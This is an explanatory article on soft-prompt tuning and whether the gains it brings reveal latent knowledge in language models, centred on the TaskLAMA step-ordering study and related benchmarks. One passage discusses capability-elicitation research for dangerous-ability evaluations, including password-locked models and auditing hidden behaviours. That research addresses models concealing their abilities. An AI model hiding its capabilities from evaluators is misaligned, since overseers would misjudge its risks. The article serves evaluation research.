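# Soft-prompt tuning and what it shows about latent knowledge in language models

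## What is soft-prompt tuning, and what would it mean for a model to know something already?

Soft-prompt tuning adapts a language model to a task without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set during its original training. A researcher instead trains a short sequence of vectors, called a soft prompt, and places it in the model's input next to the question. Researchers call the model frozen because its weights stay fixed. The method appeared in 2020 and 2021, and at first attracted interest because one copy of a large model could serve many tasks, each with its own small file of vectors. It later drew attention because soft prompts sometimes raise a model's score far above what written prompts achieve. In a 2023 study, accuracy at judging which step of a task must come first rose from about 48% to 79%. Since the weights did not change, the model may have known the answers already.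 Whether it did depends on what counts as knowing and on what the training examples may have put into the vectors.

### How the training works

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table. The network's layers then transform the whole sequence of vectors, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. A written prompt can only supply vectors from the table, but the layers can process other vectors too, so a soft prompt can use vectors that don't correspond to any token.

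Lester and Constant (2022) describe the training loop in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*. The training program attaches a fixed number of vectors, say 20, to the front of each embedded input and runs the model on the combined sequence. It compares the model's prediction with the correct answer from the tuning set (the labelled examples) and computes a loss, a number that grows as the correct answer becomes less probable. Backpropagation then works out how a small change in each number in the prompt vectors would change the loss. The program adjusts only those vectors to reduce the loss, then repeats the process. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used 100 vectors, batches of 32 examples and 30,000 steps as their standard settings.

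In symbols, let P be the soft prompt, a table of m vectors with d numbers each. Let E(x) be the embedded question, y the correct answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, D the tuning set and θ₀ the frozen weights. Training looks for

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[-\sum_{t} \log p_{\theta_0}\big(y_t \mid [P; E(x)],\, y_{<t}\big)\Big]$$

that is, for the vectors under which the frozen model gives the correct answers the highest probability. The weights θ₀ appear in the formula but not under the "arg min", and that is what sets the method apart from ordinary fine-tuning. The objective is still in use: Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, divide it by the length of the answer and train soft prompts of 256 vectors on recent models.

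Tuning ten prompt vectors of dimension 4,096 trains 40,960 numbers, about one for every 270,000 weights in an 11-billion-weight model. But a thousand yes-or-no answers in a tuning set contain at most 1,000 bits, while 40,960 numbers stored at 16 bits each can nominally hold more than 650,000. A soft prompt's small size therefore doesn't prove that it carries little information from its examples.

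The vectors can start as random numbers or as copies of real words' embeddings. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes starting from a whole written instruction, which training then moves away from its original wording. In earlier experiments, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant found that the starting point made a large difference in small models and none in their largest. The finished prompt seldom forms a readable instruction, although individual vectors often lie near clusters of related words.

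### What each method can change

Soft prompts are one of several related methods that differ in which part of the model's computation they can act on. The table's shares for soft prompts and prefixes come from Lester and colleagues' counts for T5, Google's family of language models.

| Method | What it changes | Numbers trained, as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Which tokens stand in the input | None |
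| Soft prompt | Free vectors at the input layer | Under 0.01% in models above a billion weights |
| Prefix at every layer | Free vectors at the input and in every layer above it | 0.1–1% |
| Low-rank update | The weight matrices, within a narrow range of possible changes | Depends on the chosen rank |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 100% |

Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the text, and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out its reasoning first, both use written prompts. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) classifies a low-rank update as a reparameterisation. This method trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original weight matrix, instead of learning a full correction to it.

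Soft prompts and prefixes give the network extra vectors to process without changing its function, while low-rank updates and full fine-tuning change the function itself. The number of trained parameters does not capture this difference. A rank-4 update to a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix trains 32,768 parameters, fewer than ten 4,096-dimensional prompt vectors contain, but it changes how that matrix transforms every input.

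*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) sets out a strict order of expressive power among methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Any written prompt is also a possible soft prompt, since its embeddings are vectors, and any soft prompt is a possible prefix, which adds trained vectors at every layer. The paper compared soft prompts with prefixes on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using a task of turning tables of restaurant data into sentences. Ten trained vectors at the input reached a BLEU score (overlap with human-written references) of 62.2, and twenty did no better, at 61.9. Prefixes reached 69.7, slightly above the 68.2 of full fine-tuning. Even a prefix works through the frozen weights, which limit what it can do.

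### Origins in 2021

In 2020, GPT-3 showed that a frozen model could take on new tasks from a written description and a few examples. This was convenient, but much less accurate than fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion weights scored 71.8, while a fully fine-tuned T5 with 11 billion scored 89.3. Several groups then had much the same idea within a few months, which was to keep the model frozen and use training to find the prompt.

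In *Learning How to Ask*, Qin and Eisner (2021) queried BERT, a model that fills in blanks, for facts such as the year of a person's death. The prompt "performed until his death in" may work for a male singer but mislead the model about a female painter, and they reasoned that training could reduce the influence of the unhelpful words. On a collection of facts called T-REx, the larger BERT gave the right answer 28.9% of the time with handwritten prompts. Training the vectors of those same prompts raised this to 51.1%, and training prompts that began as random vectors gave 51.9%. Qin and Eisner concluded that language models contain more knowledge than people had realised.

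A soft prompt could gain a good deal in Qin and Eisner's tests simply by learning which answers occur, because some of their data had as few as six distinct answers and the usual split let the same answers appear in both training and test examples. They therefore ran a harder version in which training and test examples shared no answers, and soft prompts still brought some benefit. This result supports their conclusion, but in a weaker form than the headline figures suggest.

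Li and Liang followed with prefix-tuning in January 2021. In April, Lester and colleagues simplified the method by training only vectors at the input, and tested it on models of different sizes. With small T5 models, it performed well below full fine-tuning, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 11 billion parameters, the soft prompt matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE with over 20,000 times fewer trained parameters.

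Later that year, *P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) confirmed both parts of this with other models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, a model with 355 million weights scored 62.3% with input-only soft prompts and 86.9% with full fine-tuning. Training vectors at every layer, instead of only at the input, raised the soft-prompt score to 84.8%. At 10 billion weights, input-only prompts and full fine-tuning scored about the same, 88.8% and 88.7%. Input-only prompts also did badly on tasks that need a label for each word, such as finding names in a text.

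Lester and Constant suspect that size matters so much because a larger model needs less of a "push" towards a given task, and their largest model did well even with a single prompt vector. This fits the idea that the model already had the ability and the prompt merely elicited it, but doesn't establish it. A single vector in that model still holds 4,096 numbers, and a better model may also learn something new more quickly from the same examples.

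### Eliciting and teaching

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish between eliciting an ability and teaching it. Training elicits an ability when it brings out structure that the model already had but did not readily use, and teaches it when it adds predictive structure that the model lacked. Latent knowledge, in this sense, is information or skill that a model has but does not show in its ordinary answers.

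*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical test. A model *exhibits* an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the ability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the ability. For translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt could ask for the style of a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because the knowledge would then come from the prompt.

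Anyone can read a written prompt to check whether it contains the dictionary, but nobody can check a soft prompt that way. The soft prompt is 40,960 numbers trained on labelled examples, and they might amount to "answer as a translator would" or to a compressed piece of the dictionary. The test of possession is sound, but applying it to soft prompts requires another way to find out what the prompt contains.

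Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define what a model already has by the behaviours it can produce instead of by the content it holds. Their "accessible support" is the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a given budget of sampling, search and training. Making those behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and enlarging the set is creation. An ability that shows up once in a thousand attempts was therefore there already, and a training run that makes it reliable may raise the score hugely without creating anything. The answer depends on the budget, because a behaviour that is out of reach in ten attempts may be accessible in ten thousand. Li and Liu insist that a higher score does not by itself show whether training elicited an ability or created it, which is true under either definition.

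Sometimes it is clear that a model already knew something, because the intervention is too small to have taught it much. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens of a model's response can bring its reasoning close to that of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Choosing two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 33 bits, far too few to describe how to reason. A soft prompt has no such limit, so this argument can't show whether the model already had the ability.

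### What a tuning set can supply

The labelled examples can contribute four different things, and they bear on latent knowledge in different ways.

A model may have the right answer but give it in a format that the marking program rejects. In an extreme case reported by Lester and colleagues, several mid-sized models scored 0% on many tasks, even after tuning, because they never produced one of the permitted labels. They copied parts of the question or returned nothing. Such a score doesn't show whether the model could do the task. Donoway and colleagues note that format is simple and quickly learned, so a rapid early improvement may come almost entirely from learning the format. They advise scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

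Another factor is the labelling convention, meaning which of several defensible answers the tester wants and under what name. A model asked what 2 + 2 is could correctly reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example may be enough to show which is wanted. If m readings of a task are equally likely and an example fits only one of them, the example removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty, or 3 bits for eight readings. Much of the benefit of written examples seems to come from narrowing down the task in this way. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that whether the examples had correct labels made little difference in few-shot prompting. That finding does not transfer directly to soft prompts, because soft-prompt tuning uses the labels to compute every update to the vectors.

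The answers also have statistical regularities. If 70% of the correct answers are "yes", a prompt that makes the model always answer "yes" scores 70% without the model using the questions at all. Qin and Eisner's six-answer data had a regularity that a prompt could exploit in this way.

Finally, the examples may supply new facts or procedures, as a dictionary in the prompt does. If they contain information that answers the test questions, or show a method the model could not previously carry out, a gain may come from teaching the model something it did not already know.

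Format and convention count as elicitation, since the model lacked only an understanding of what the tester wanted. A learned regularity is information from the tuning set, so strictly it counts as teaching, but it teaches the model about the test rather than the subject. A single training run can put all four into the same few vectors, and the final accuracy does not separate them.

### Why untuned answers are a poor guide

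Donoway and colleagues point out that a model can get the same score before tuning whether an ability is latent or absent. A low score on plain questions therefore shows that the model does not exhibit the ability, but not whether the model has it. Proving that the ability is absent is harder, because a prompt nobody has tried might bring it out. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have repeatedly drawn latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

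Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they decide how to deploy it, and a test that relies on prompting alone may underestimate them. This is why evaluators are interested in tuning as a test, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists the soft prompt among the things they can train for this purpose. But tuning can also overestimate what the model could already do, if the model learned the skill from the tuning data.

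Latent and absent abilities call for different precautions. Someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with a handful of examples and little computing power. Teaching an absent one takes more information, and Donoway and colleagues argue that this barrier is more predictable as well as higher. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use this difference to audit models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They train only a small fraction of the parameters in a low-rank update, and find that models need fewer trained parameters to pick up behaviours they already had than behaviours they had never shown.

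## What did soft-prompt tuning reveal about the order of steps in a task?

In the Google Research study *TaskLAMA* (2023), Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues tested how well a language model can break a large everyday task, such as planning a wedding or becoming a travel agent, into steps, and whether it can tell which steps have to wait for others. They used PaLM 62B, a model with 62 billion weights that Google had introduced in 2022. Its accuracy was about 48% with ten worked examples in its prompt and about 79% with a soft prompt of ten vectors.

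### Tasks, steps and dependencies

TaskLAMA is a collection of 1,612 tasks. Yuan and colleagues took 711 of them from an earlier dataset based on Wunderlist, a to-do-list application, and 901 from popular search queries beginning with "how to". For each task, annotators wrote down their assumptions, for example that a wedding would take place in Italy, and then listed the steps. Each step had to start with a verb, describe one action and make sense on its own. This produced 12,118 steps, about 7.5 per task.

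A second group of annotators marked the temporal dependencies by drawing each task as a graph, with an arrow from one step to another wherever the first had to come before the second. If no path of arrows connects two steps, a person can do them in either order. In the graph for making mayonnaise, four of the nine steps are interchangeable. The annotators drew 11,105 arrows, an average of 6.9 per task. They needed three rounds of training to draw the graphs properly. In the early rounds, some drew a simple chain, some left out arrows, and some misunderstood what a temporal dependency was.

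Yuan and colleagues found that 34% of the test tasks in the Wunderlist dataset had a near-duplicate or a closely related task in the training set. One test task was to build a wooden privacy fence, and one training task was to build a wood privacy fence. To avoid this overlap in their own data, they sorted their tasks into 621 clusters with similar wording and put each cluster entirely into one set. The training set has 965 tasks, the validation set 169 and the test set 478. A soft prompt therefore can't do well on the test by storing the answers for particular tasks, but it can still learn patterns that hold across many tasks, such as that people gather materials before they use them.

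### From 48% to 79%

In the main test, PaLM received the name of a task and two of its steps, and had to answer yes or no when asked whether to do one before the other. It did not see the other steps. The few-shot prompt contained ten such questions with their answers. In the chain-of-thought version, each answer also came with a handwritten reason.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no dependency" | 53.8% |
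| Few-shot prompting | 47.5% |
| Few-shot prompting with chain of thought | 49.6% |
| Soft prompt of ten vectors | 78.6% |

Both written prompts did worse than a program that answers "no" every time. That program is the fairer baseline, and against it the soft prompt gained 24.8 percentage points instead of 31.1. This is still a large improvement, cutting the share of wrong answers from 46.2% to 21.4%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that an understanding of temporal dependency "does not surface out of the box" and needs some tuning. Their wording suggests that the model already had this understanding. Frozen PaLM and ten trained vectors can do the task together, but the accuracies don't show how much each contributed.

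Because of the cost, Yuan and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Chance in the choice of test questions cannot explain the result, because the standard error would be about two percentage points even if each of the 478 test tasks counted as a single observation. But one run doesn't show how much the score would change with another ten examples or a different starting point for the soft prompt. The two-point difference between the written prompts could easily come from the examples, so it gives no reason to think that chain of thought helped. Yuan and colleagues also give no human score on these questions, so it is unclear how close 78.6% is to the best that anyone could do.

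### Why the few-shot score is so low

A score below 53.8% may mean that PaLM said "yes" too often. Let *a* be the share of "yes" answers when "yes" was correct, and *b* the share when "no" was correct. Since 46.2% of the correct answers were "yes", the accuracy is

$$0.462\,a + 0.538\,(1-b).$$

If PaLM had ignored the content of the questions, *a* and *b* would be equal, and it would have reached 47.5% by saying "yes" 83% of the time. Yuan and colleagues do not split the score by answer, so this is only one of the patterns consistent with it. But the formula also limits how much skill a bias could hide. At 47.5% accuracy, *a* can exceed *b* by at most 2.4 percentage points, and it reaches that limit only if PaLM said "yes" to nearly everything. With chain of thought, the limit is 6.3 points. PaLM's few-shot answers therefore contained almost no usable information about the order of steps.

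The information might still have been present in the probabilities behind the answers. Suppose PaLM gave "yes" a probability of 95% for dependent steps and 80% for independent ones. It would answer "yes" in both cases, even though the probabilities differed. Raising the cut-off for "yes" to 90% would separate the two, and a researcher would have to learn only that one number from the training tasks. Yuan and colleagues report no such test. It would have been useful, because a high score after adjusting one number would be strong evidence that PaLM already contained the information.

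The soft prompt did more than correct a general leaning towards "yes". Always giving the same answer would score at most 53.8%, so to reach 78.6% the tuned model had to respond differently to different pairs of steps.

### Ten examples against thousands

The two methods also used very different amounts of data. Few-shot prompting used ten labelled examples, while the tuning ran for 14,000 training steps with four examples each, for a total of 56,000 presentations, many of them repeats. A task with 7.5 steps has about 24 pairs, so the 965 training tasks contain roughly 24,000 pairs, and the tuning would have gone through them two to three times if it used each pair once per pass. The soft prompt was still trained on thousands of answers that the written prompt did not contain.

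The comparison therefore changes both the form of the prompt and the number of examples. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting on models of 125 million to 30 billion weights, using the same models and the same number of examples for both. The two methods generalised about equally well to unfamiliar data. The study did not test soft prompts or PaLM, but its result is a good reason not to credit the soft prompt itself with the whole gain. Training a soft prompt on the same ten examples, and then on 100, 1,000 and so on, would separate the two influences. Yuan and colleagues report only the result for the full training set.

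A related dataset, *proScript*, does have such a learning curve. Sakaguchi, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) collected 6,414 short plans for everyday activities such as baking a cake. They gave a model the events of a plan in random order and trained it to write out the arrows that show their correct order. They measured F1, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that the model finds. Random arrows scored 21.0 and people scored 89.3. After ordinary fine-tuning, T5 with 11 billion weights scored 52.3 with 100 training plans, 60.6 with 1,000 and 75.7 with all 3,252.

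T5 was still improving quickly when it had about as many training plans as TaskLAMA provides, and it gained more between 1,000 and 3,252 plans than between 100 and 1,000. A model that only has to learn the answer format and the labelling convention should level off early. The late gain suggests that the training plans taught T5 more about how events depend on each other, or at least that it needed many examples to use what it had learned in pretraining. The comparison with PaLM is loose, because T5 is smaller and older, the training changed all its weights, and it had to produce a whole graph instead of one word.

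A better written prompt can also substitute for many training examples. Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*, tried the same arrow-drawing task with 15 written examples and no training. The largest GPT-3 model they used scored 48.9, and a smaller one scored 10.6. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code, scored 56.2 when they presented each plan as a small Python program, beating T5 trained on 100 plans. Few-shot scores on step order thus depend heavily on the model and the layout of the prompt, but Yuan and colleagues tested one model and one layout for each kind of prompt.

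### How much can a classifier learn from pairs alone?

Models far smaller than PaLM can learn to order steps if they are trained on enough pairs. In *Reasoning about Goals, Steps, and Temporal Ordering with WikiHow*, Zhang, Lyu and Callison-Burch (2020) trained several models on 836,128 pairs of neighbouring steps from how-to articles to predict which step came first. BERT reached 81.9% accuracy and a related model, RoBERTa, reached 83.5%, compared with 50% for guessing and 97.5% for people.

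A small classifier wouldn't necessarily reach 79% on TaskLAMA. Zhang, Lyu and Callison-Burch had about 35 times as many pairs, and one of the two steps always came first, so their models never had to recognise that an order was optional. *proScript* had less data and included optional orders. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa to judge pairs of events separately, then assembled its judgements into a graph, which scored 61.3. That is well above the score for random arrows, but below the 67.6 that T5 reached with the same method. In both studies, a modest network learned a good deal about order from labelled pairs and could apply it to new plans.

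RoBERTa and BERT had also been trained on large amounts of text beforehand, so some of what they learned here may have been latent knowledge too. A much simpler network in *SkillGraph* (2026) had no general knowledge of language to draw on. Its task was to put the software tools that an AI agent calls into a working order. The network had three layers and was trained on eight features from a graph of tool use. It did better on every measure of order than a prompted LLaMA model with 8 billion weights, and adding examples to LLaMA's prompt didn't help it to generalise. A trained method can therefore beat few-shot prompting using only what it learns from its training data.

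Yuan and colleagues did not train another classifier on TaskLAMA's pairs or run a random-model control, which would apply the same tuning to a network with random weights. Without either comparison, we cannot tell how many of the 24.8 points could have come from the training pairs without PaLM's knowledge.

### Which pairs count as dependent?

Yuan and colleagues write that they tested "each pair of nodes", meaning each pair of steps in a graph. They don't say whether they asked about each pair in one direction or both, or how they labelled indirect dependencies. For example, if buying flour must come before mixing the dough, and mixing before baking, then buying flour must come before baking, even if the annotators drew no arrow between the two.

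Based on the published totals, tasks average 7.5 steps and 6.9 arrows, so arrows directly connect at most about 28% of pairs of steps. If only direct arrows counted, "yes" would be the right answer to at most 28% of the questions, or 14% if each pair came up in both directions. The actual share was 46.2%, so it is likely that indirect dependencies also counted or that Yuan and colleagues left out many of the independent pairs.

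Direction affects which kind of knowledge the test measures. Suppose first that indirect dependencies counted and that every pair of steps was presented in both orders. At most half the answers could then be "yes", because two steps cannot each have to come before the other. If 46.2% were "yes", about 92% of pairs would have a fixed order, and most tasks would be close to a single chain. A model could then score about 96% by answering "yes" only when the steps were in their usual order, even if it could not tell which steps were interchangeable.

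If each pair came up once, always with the earlier step in the list named first, a model that relied on the usual order would say "yes" every time and score 46.2%, very close to PaLM's few-shot result. To do better, it would have to judge whether the order was compulsory. A tuned score of 78.6% would be impressive on this version of the test but rather poor on the two-way version.

The wording of the question adds to the difficulty. A person asked whether to chop the onions before the carrots might reasonably say yes, because a recipe has to list one first, but the TaskLAMA label would be "no". The annotators took three rounds of training to learn this convention, and PaLM had only ten examples. A soft prompt trained on thousands of labels had plenty of chances to learn it, and the part of the gain that came from learning it would count as elicitation.

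### When the model writes its own steps

In a second test, PaLM wrote the steps of each task itself, and Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of turning its list into a graph. They matched each generated step with the most similar step in the annotators' graph. They then compared the steps immediately before each matched pair, and separately those immediately after, using Rouge-1, which counts overlapping single words.

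| How the arrows were chosen | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|
| Written order, as a simple chain | 18.3 | 17.3 |
| Few-shot prompting on each pair | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Few-shot with chain of thought on each pair | 14.0 | 13.7 |
| Soft prompt on each pair | 18.0 | 17.4 |
| Comparing the probabilities of reordered lists | 18.4 | 17.2 |

The tuned judge again beat the written prompts, but it did no better than assuming that each step in the list depends on the one before. Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that language models are good at writing steps in the right order but poor at judging individual pairs of steps.

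The test can't show that PaLM already encoded the order before tuning and failed only when asked about it directly, because a soft-prompted model wrote the lists. The soft prompt was trained on the annotators' lists for the 965 training tasks and may have learned from them how to arrange steps. Yuan and colleagues do not report the same comparison for lists that PaLM wrote with a few-shot prompt.

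The method in the last row of the table needed no yes-or-no answers. It made many copies of the soft-prompted list, each with two steps swapped, and kept the half to which the model assigned higher probability. If two steps appeared in different orders across the remaining copies, the method treated them as interchangeable. Each copy differed from the original list by only one swap, so the results still depended heavily on the original order, though the method is an attractive way to get at knowledge that direct questions miss.

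The near-tie with the simple chain is also weaker evidence against the tuned judge than it might seem. PaLM's steps often differ in content or wording from the annotators' steps, which lowers all the scores and makes differences between the methods hard to see. The judge may also have lost points for correct answers. If it answered "yes" to indirect dependencies, a step would have extra predecessors that are not in the annotators' graph. Yuan and colleagues explain how they removed circular dependencies but mention no way of removing indirect ones. When they merged two generated lists, which left no single written order to fall back on, the tuned judge scored 13.1 and few-shot prompting scored 10.3.

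Soft prompts helped less with writing the steps. Few-shot PaLM scored 33.1 for word overlap with the annotators' lists, and the soft prompt raised this to 38.7. On a measure that pairs steps with similar meaning, the score rose from 40.1 to 43.6. The best method based on search queries reached only 16.4 and 34.8 on the two measures, so PaLM was already fairly good at this without tuning. One plausible reason is that lists of instructions are common on the web, while yes-or-no questions about two isolated steps are rare.

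The evidence that PaLM already had the ability is stronger for this part of the study. Yuan and colleagues had PaLM write several lists for each task from a few-shot prompt and trained a small BERT model to pick the best one. This raised the scores to 36.6 for word overlap and 42.7 for matching steps, well over half of the soft prompt's gain. BERT only chose among lists that untuned PaLM had produced, so PaLM could already write better lists than it usually did. By Li and Liu's definition, making such lists more frequent is elicitation. However, the scores depend on a training set from which BERT learned what a good list looks like. Yuan and colleagues have no comparable result for the yes-or-no questions, where the soft prompt made the greater difference.

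### Do later tests show the same gap?

PaLM's difficulty with order was typical of models at the time. *TimeBench* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on a wide range of questions about time, and the best few-shot average was 19.4 points below the human average. On questions about the order of events that a story implies without stating, GPT-4 scored 62.8% with examples and 66.4% when the examples included reasoning, against 82.5% for people. Without examples, asking for reasoning lowered its score from 64.8% to 58.0%, so the failure of chain of thought on TaskLAMA was not unique to PaLM.

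Lal, Cohen and colleagues (2024) came closer to the TaskLAMA question in *CaT-BENCH*. They took 57 recipes with known dependencies and asked models whether one step must happen before, or after, another. Their method is more explicit than that of Yuan and colleagues. Indirect dependencies count, half the right answers are "yes", and the questions are split evenly between "before" and "after". The models were given each recipe in its normal order, so they only had to determine whether the order of the two steps was necessary.

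Most models did little better than chance. When GPT-4o gave only an answer, its F1 was 0.49, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. It recognised 92% of the dependent pairs but also answered "yes" for 81% of the independent ones. Lal and colleagues suspect that models treat the order on the page as a sign of dependence. PaLM may have had a similar bias, although it saw only two steps at a time. In a sample of GPT-4o's mistakes, 40% involved steps that were connected only through another step, which shows how much the treatment of indirect dependencies can affect a score.

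Unlike PaLM, GPT-4o improved a great deal without any training. Five examples chosen for their similarity to each question raised its F1 to 0.68. Asking it to answer first and then explain raised it to 0.70, while asking it to reason before answering gave only 0.60. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it replies, reached 0.80 with no examples. Yuan and colleagues left careful selection of examples to future work, so few-shot PaLM might also have done better with well-chosen ones.

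More recently, Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi (2026), in *MATEO*, used both written prompts and training to test whether models could tell if one recipe step comes before another, after it or is independent of it. The models saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times to score. A pair connected only through other steps never counted as independent. The recipes come with photographs, but the text-only scores are the closest comparison with TaskLAMA. The table shows them beside the earlier results, with the best written prompt for each model.

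| Source, model and measure | Plain question | Best written prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues: PaLM 62B, accuracy | – | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Lal and colleagues: GPT-4o, F1 | 0.49 | 0.70 | – |
| Roccabruna and colleagues: Qwen2.5-VL-72B, accuracy in both orders | 0.14 | 0.57 | – |
| Roccabruna and colleagues: GPT-5.1, accuracy in both orders | 0.07 | 0.62 | – |
| Roccabruna and colleagues: InternVL3.5-8B, accuracy in both orders | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

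All the models in *MATEO* did very badly when asked a plain question. Roccabruna and colleagues then added written rules that explained what "before", "after" and "independent" meant and told the model to answer every question. This raised Qwen's accuracy from 0.14 to 0.53. The rules contained nothing about cooking, so Qwen must already have known a good deal about how recipe steps depend on each other. Among these tests, this is the clearest case of a low score that came from misunderstanding the task.

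GPT-5.1 gained less from the rules, which took it from 0.07 to 0.27. It reached 0.62 with a prompt that made it work out what each step required and produced. That prompt also let it choose one of three labels instead of answering three separate questions, so the easier format may account for part of the improvement. Roccabruna and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on only a fifth of the questions, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others.

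InternVL, a model with 8 billion weights, is the nearest parallel to PaLM. It scored 0.31 with the rules in its prompt, 0.46 with worked examples, and 0.61 after fine-tuning with a low-rank update, using the prompt with the rules. Training beat all the written prompts, as it did on TaskLAMA, but by 15 points instead of 29. The training set had about 12,000 examples, so the comparison is again between a handful of examples and thousands. Much of the change was in consistency. When the model was also given the photographs, it gave compatible answers to both orders of a dependent pair 34% of the time with its best written prompt and 76% after training.

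Small changes in wording also affect these scores. In *ISO-Bench* (2025), which shows one step as a picture, most models did slightly better when asked whether a step must come after another than when asked whether it must come before. In *MATEO*, the reversed order was usually harder. PaLM's two few-shot scores come from a single wording, and another might have given different results.

### Sorting steps and judging dependence

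Models do much better when they can sort a whole list. Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, shuffled recipes of six to eight steps and asked models to restore the order. They used only recipes that seemed to have a strict order. They report Kendall's tau, which compares the number of pairs in the right order, C, with the number in the wrong order, D:

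$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

for a list of n steps. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. Qwen3-8B, with no examples and its reasoning mode switched on, had a tau of 0.92, which means that it got 96% of pairs right. Even Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights had a tau of 0.70, or 85% of pairs. Three examples raised this to 0.83, and five added nothing more. For Qwen, examples made the results worse.

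Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, a close relative, had scored no better than chance on the yes-or-no questions in *CaT-BENCH*. The recipes were different, but the contrast is too large for that to explain. Evidently, a model can be good at the usual order of steps without knowing which orders are compulsory. If TaskLAMA's questions were mostly about compulsory orders, PaLM could have written sensible lists and still lacked the knowledge to answer the questions.

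Restoring the exact order of a complete list of steps is still hard for recent models. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, restored the exact order in 63.0% of them. Its score was 86.8% for procedures with two steps and 33.1% for those with nine or more. When the same model wrote complete plans of its own, an automatic judge found no critical error in 92.1% of them.

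Much of this gap comes from the scoring, though it resembles the difference Yuan and colleagues saw in PaLM between writing steps and judging their order. The automatic judge accepts a reordered plan if it still works, while the reordering test accepts only the original order, even where two steps could be swapped. Nine steps can be arranged in 362,880 orders, so 33.1% is far above chance. Rahmani and colleagues also found that models that reorder steps well tend to write valid plans, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across 14 model configurations.

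### What newer models can show about PaLM

A newer model that judges step order well without tuning shows that the task makes sense and that a model can learn it without TaskLAMA's labels, but not that PaLM had learned it by 2022. Newer models have been trained on more text, and most have had further training to follow instructions or to reason. Some may also have seen the test material, since TaskLAMA is free to download and wikiHow is public. After adjusting for length and subject, Rahmani and colleagues found that exact reordering was 8.3 points lower on average on wikiHow articles from 2026, which almost none of the models in *StepBench* could have seen. The two sets of articles differ in other ways too, so memorization may explain only part of the drop.

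None of these later tests used PaLM or TaskLAMA's own pairs. Their most relevant result is that Qwen gained 39 points from a set of rules that contained no facts about recipes, so a model can know a lot about step order and still fail nearly every question. This makes it easier to believe that PaLM knew more than its few-shot answers showed. But PaLM had ten worked examples, which should have conveyed at least part of what Qwen learned from the rules. Misunderstanding the task is therefore a less likely explanation for PaLM's failure than for Qwen's, and the case for latent knowledge is weaker for PaLM.

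## Could the soft prompt have learned the answers from its tuning set?

The tuning set can supply some of the extra answers that a model gives with a soft prompt, as a group at Princeton showed in 2021. Early studies often treated these gains as a measure of what the model already knew. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of the method called P-tuning on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge. MegatronLM, a model with 11 billion weights, got 23.1% of the questions right with handwritten prompts and 64.2% with trained ones. Its weights had not changed, and Liu and colleagues took this as strong evidence that language models "capture far more knowledge than people previously believed". Qin and Eisner interpreted their own results the same way. The tuning examples were different facts from the test questions, so the model seemed to be the only possible source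 of the extra answers.

### Why LAMA scores looked like a lower bound

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a test of how many facts a language model learns in its original training. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. Petroni and colleagues count a model as knowing this fact if it completes "Dante was born in …" correctly. Later studies mostly use the part of LAMA that comes from Wikidata, a large public database. This part covers 41 relations, with up to 1,000 facts each. Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence per relation, kept only facts with a one-token answer, and supplied no training data.

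A handwritten sentence like this works for every subject, so it contains no information about Dante in particular. Apart from the occasional lucky guess, a correct answer must come from the model's weights. The model may also know the answer but fail because of the wording, so the score should be a lower bound on what it knows.

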